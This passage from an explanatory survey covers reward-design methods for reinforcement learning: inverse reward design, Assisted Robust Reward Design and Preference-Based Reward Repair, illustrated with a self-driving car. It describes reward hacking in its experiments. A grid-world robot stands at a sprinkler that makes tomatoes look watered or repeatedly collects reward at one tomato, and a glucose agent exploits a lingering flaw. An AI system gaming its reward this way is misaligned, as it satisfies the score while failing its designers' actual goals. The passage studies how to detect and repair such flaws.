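The engineer could use this to find out what the car should do when roadworks rule out the patient plan, without waiting for any roadworks. He asks our designer to choose between two rewards for the street with cyclists:

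- Reward A is −1 per minute and −5 per close pass. The car drives jerkily, with a score of −16.
- Reward B is −1 per minute and −1 per hard braking. The car squeezes past the cyclists, with a score of −15.

Neither reward produces the patient trip she would like best, so her choice shows which of the other two she finds less bad.

The program can offer the designer a list of complete rewards, or it can fix most of the weights and leave one or a few for the designer to set. It picks the question with the highest information gain, as in other forms of active elicitation. In simulations with flights and a small navigation task, as few as five questions using randomly chosen short lists led to better behaviour in new environments than IRD with the full range of rewards. Choosing the lists for their information gain worked better still. Long lists were more informative at first because they quickly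 revealed the best behaviour, but short ones became more useful once the remaining uncertainty was about how the designer ranked the other behaviours.

A simulated designer answered all of these questions. The researchers suspect that people choose more accurately from a short list than from a huge range of rewards, but they didn't test this. Their method also can't find the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment. Our designer's choice between A and B is informative only because the engineer put cyclists on the street.

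### Looking for the environment where the reward fails

Someone therefore has to choose the environments, and He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, give this job to the program. Their program looks for situations where the current reward may fail, so that the designer meets them during development and not after the car is on the road. It repeats four steps:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the environments she has seen so far.
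2. The program uses IRD to update the probabilities of the candidate rewards.
3. It samples new environments and estimates how much it would learn from her next reward if it showed her each one.
4. It shows her the most informative environment, along with what the car would do there, and she revises the reward.

In our example, another road with lorries would give the program no information about close passes. The street with cyclists could give it up to 0.72 bits, which is all the uncertainty in an 80% to 20% split, so the program would show her that street. If she sees what the car does and notices that a feature was missing from the list, she can add it, and the program then goes back over all her earlier rewards with the new feature included.

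He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway, where a car had to merge into the left lane among two other vehicles and two traffic cones. During development, their program could choose from about 274,000 possible arrangements. With simulated designers, it led to better rewards than a program that picked arrangements at random or one that picked the most crowded. The most crowded roads were often not the most useful, and in one case the car crashed on a fairly empty road with just two other vehicles.

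They then ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts spent 10 minutes getting to know the features, and wrote rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing environments. They were aiming for the driving they preferred, so there was no true reward to measure the results against. He and Dragan instead counted violations of seven rules at each moment of the drive:

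- going too fast
- going too slowly or backwards
- steering or accelerating too harshly
- hitting a vehicle
- hitting an object
- leaving the road
- driving in the wrong lane.

The rewards the experts wrote with the program's help led to the fewest violations on average in a separate set of test environments. This result is encouraging, but the 14 colleagues were a small and unusually expert group.

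The experts also rated how badly the car drove in the environments they saw. In several of the worst-rated environments, the car broke none of the seven rules but barely avoided a collision. Companies often test their systems with programs that look for rule violations, and such a program would have missed these cases. The violation counts miss them too, so the counts don't fully measure how much the experts' rewards improved.

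Each proposal took about four minutes of computing because the program had to plan for 500 candidate rewards in 64 environments. The program also needs a simulator that can generate the right situations; a simulator without bicycles, for example, will never show the designer a cyclist.

### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Every method so far requires the designer to write or choose rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask her to write one reward and then only compare trajectories. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps her reward and adds a correction:

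$$r_{\text{repaired}}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction $g$ is a neural network that starts near zero and learns from her comparisons. It can respond to anything the agent observes, so she doesn't have to list close passes as a feature, as long as the car's sensors register them.

In each round, the agent trains on the repaired reward, and the designer compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, which can be an older controller or a simple set of rules and doesn't have to be very good. Suppose her reference car drives jerkily. On the street with cyclists, her written reward gives the patient plan −20, the close-passing plan −15 and the jerky plan −22. The car trained on this reward passes close to the cyclists, and she picks the reference car's jerky trip over it.

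The program could make the reward agree with her in two ways. If it raises the jerky trip's score above −15, the car will learn to drive jerkily. If it lowers the close-passing trip's score below −22, the patient plan becomes the best at −20, although nobody has shown her a patient trip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour the second kind of correction, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that score some bad behaviour too highly. They train the correction to minimise

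$$L = L_{\text{choices}} + \lambda_1\, \overline{\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right]} + \lambda_2\, \overline{g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2}.$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting her choices. The second, averaged over the pairs $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ that her written reward already ranks correctly, discourages corrections to either trip. The third, averaged over the pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, discourages corrections to the trip she preferred. The program reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as it collects more pairs that the written reward ranks correctly, so that it can still make other corrections if needed.

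The method can fail if the reward scores something good too low. Suppose our designer would most enjoy a 21-minute route along the river. Her reward gives it −21, so the car takes the patient plan instead. She prefers the patient trip to the jerky reference trip, as her reward already predicts, so her answer doesn't lead the program to try the river route. The full algorithm can explore further when this seems necessary, but the researchers found that impractical in complex tasks and left it out of their experiments.

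They tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, and on a small grid world where a robot has to water tomatoes. In the grid world, the written reward also goes up when the robot stands at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered. The table compares the method with learning a reward from preferences alone. Both could use trajectories from the reference policy.

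| Task | Comparisons per round | After two rounds, against preferences alone |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 361 | About the same |
| Tomatoes | 361 | Better |
| Glucose | 1,521 | Better |
| Pandemic | 6,241 | Better |

By the end, the repaired rewards did at least as well as every alternative on all four tasks, and the agents trained on them outperformed their reference policies. These results are averages over only three training runs. Training for longer on the repaired glucose reward eventually made the agent worse, so the reward still had a flaw the agent could exploit.

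Learning from preferences alone was also less stable, as the tomato example shows. In the comparisons, trips that visited more tomatoes always won. After 1,800 comparisons, the program had learned to reward the robot whenever it entered a square with a tomato, so the robot stayed at one tomato and collected the reward repeatedly. The written reward already rewarded watering tomatoes, so the repair only had to remove the incentive to visit the sprinkler.

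The new loss and the reference policy both contributed to the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested a method by Cao and colleagues that learns a similar correction but compares the agent's trips only with one another. In the grid world, this method learned to prefer trips that passed a few tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler, and the robot never explored the rest of the map. With the usual loss instead of the new one, the robot learned to copy the reference policy, which watered only three tomatoes.

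A program made all of these comparisons by applying the softmax model to the true reward. In a single round of the pandemic task, it compared each of 79 trajectories from one policy with each of 79 from the other, making 6,241 comparisons. At one minute each, these would take a person more than 100 hours. A person could probably give similar information with far fewer judgements, but these experiments didn't test that.

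### What each method assumes about her mistakes

All five methods allow for a bad written reward, but they expect different things to be wrong with it.

| Method | Assumption | Who supplied the rewards or choices |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Her reward works well in the environment she had in mind | The researchers or a program |
| Separate rewards | Each reward works in its own environment, and her mistakes are unrelated | 330 online participants, who could see the desired path |
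| Active IRD | She can pick nearly the best reward from a limited choice | A program |
| Assisted Robust Reward Design | Each revised reward works in the environments she has seen | 14 robotics experts |
| Preference-Based Reward Repair | Her reward may be very bad, but her choices between trips are sound | A program |

The first four methods treat the designer's mistakes as random noise, but some mistakes are systematic. One participant in Booth and colleagues' study forgot that rewards add up over time and wrote a reward that favoured drinking forever. An IRD agent would assume that drinking forever was close to what the designer wanted in the training environment, and so would take the mistake for a preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors to later work. Until someone models them, IRD is safest when the designer has watched the agent in the training environment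 and approved of what it did. If she tuned the reward to suit one learning algorithm, IRD also has to predict how that algorithm behaves, since a perfect planner might behave differently given the same reward.

Reward repair doesn't need the engineer's reward to work anywhere. If she compared an agent that only drinks with one that also eats, she would pick the second, and the program would lower the score for endless drinking. But she has to see the problem in the trips she compares. Those trips, like her own rides, would rarely reveal a 1 in 200 chance of a crash, so she may well prefer the faster trip. An IRD car that plans for the worst case would avoid the risk if her prior includes collision penalties well above the 1,000 she wrote.
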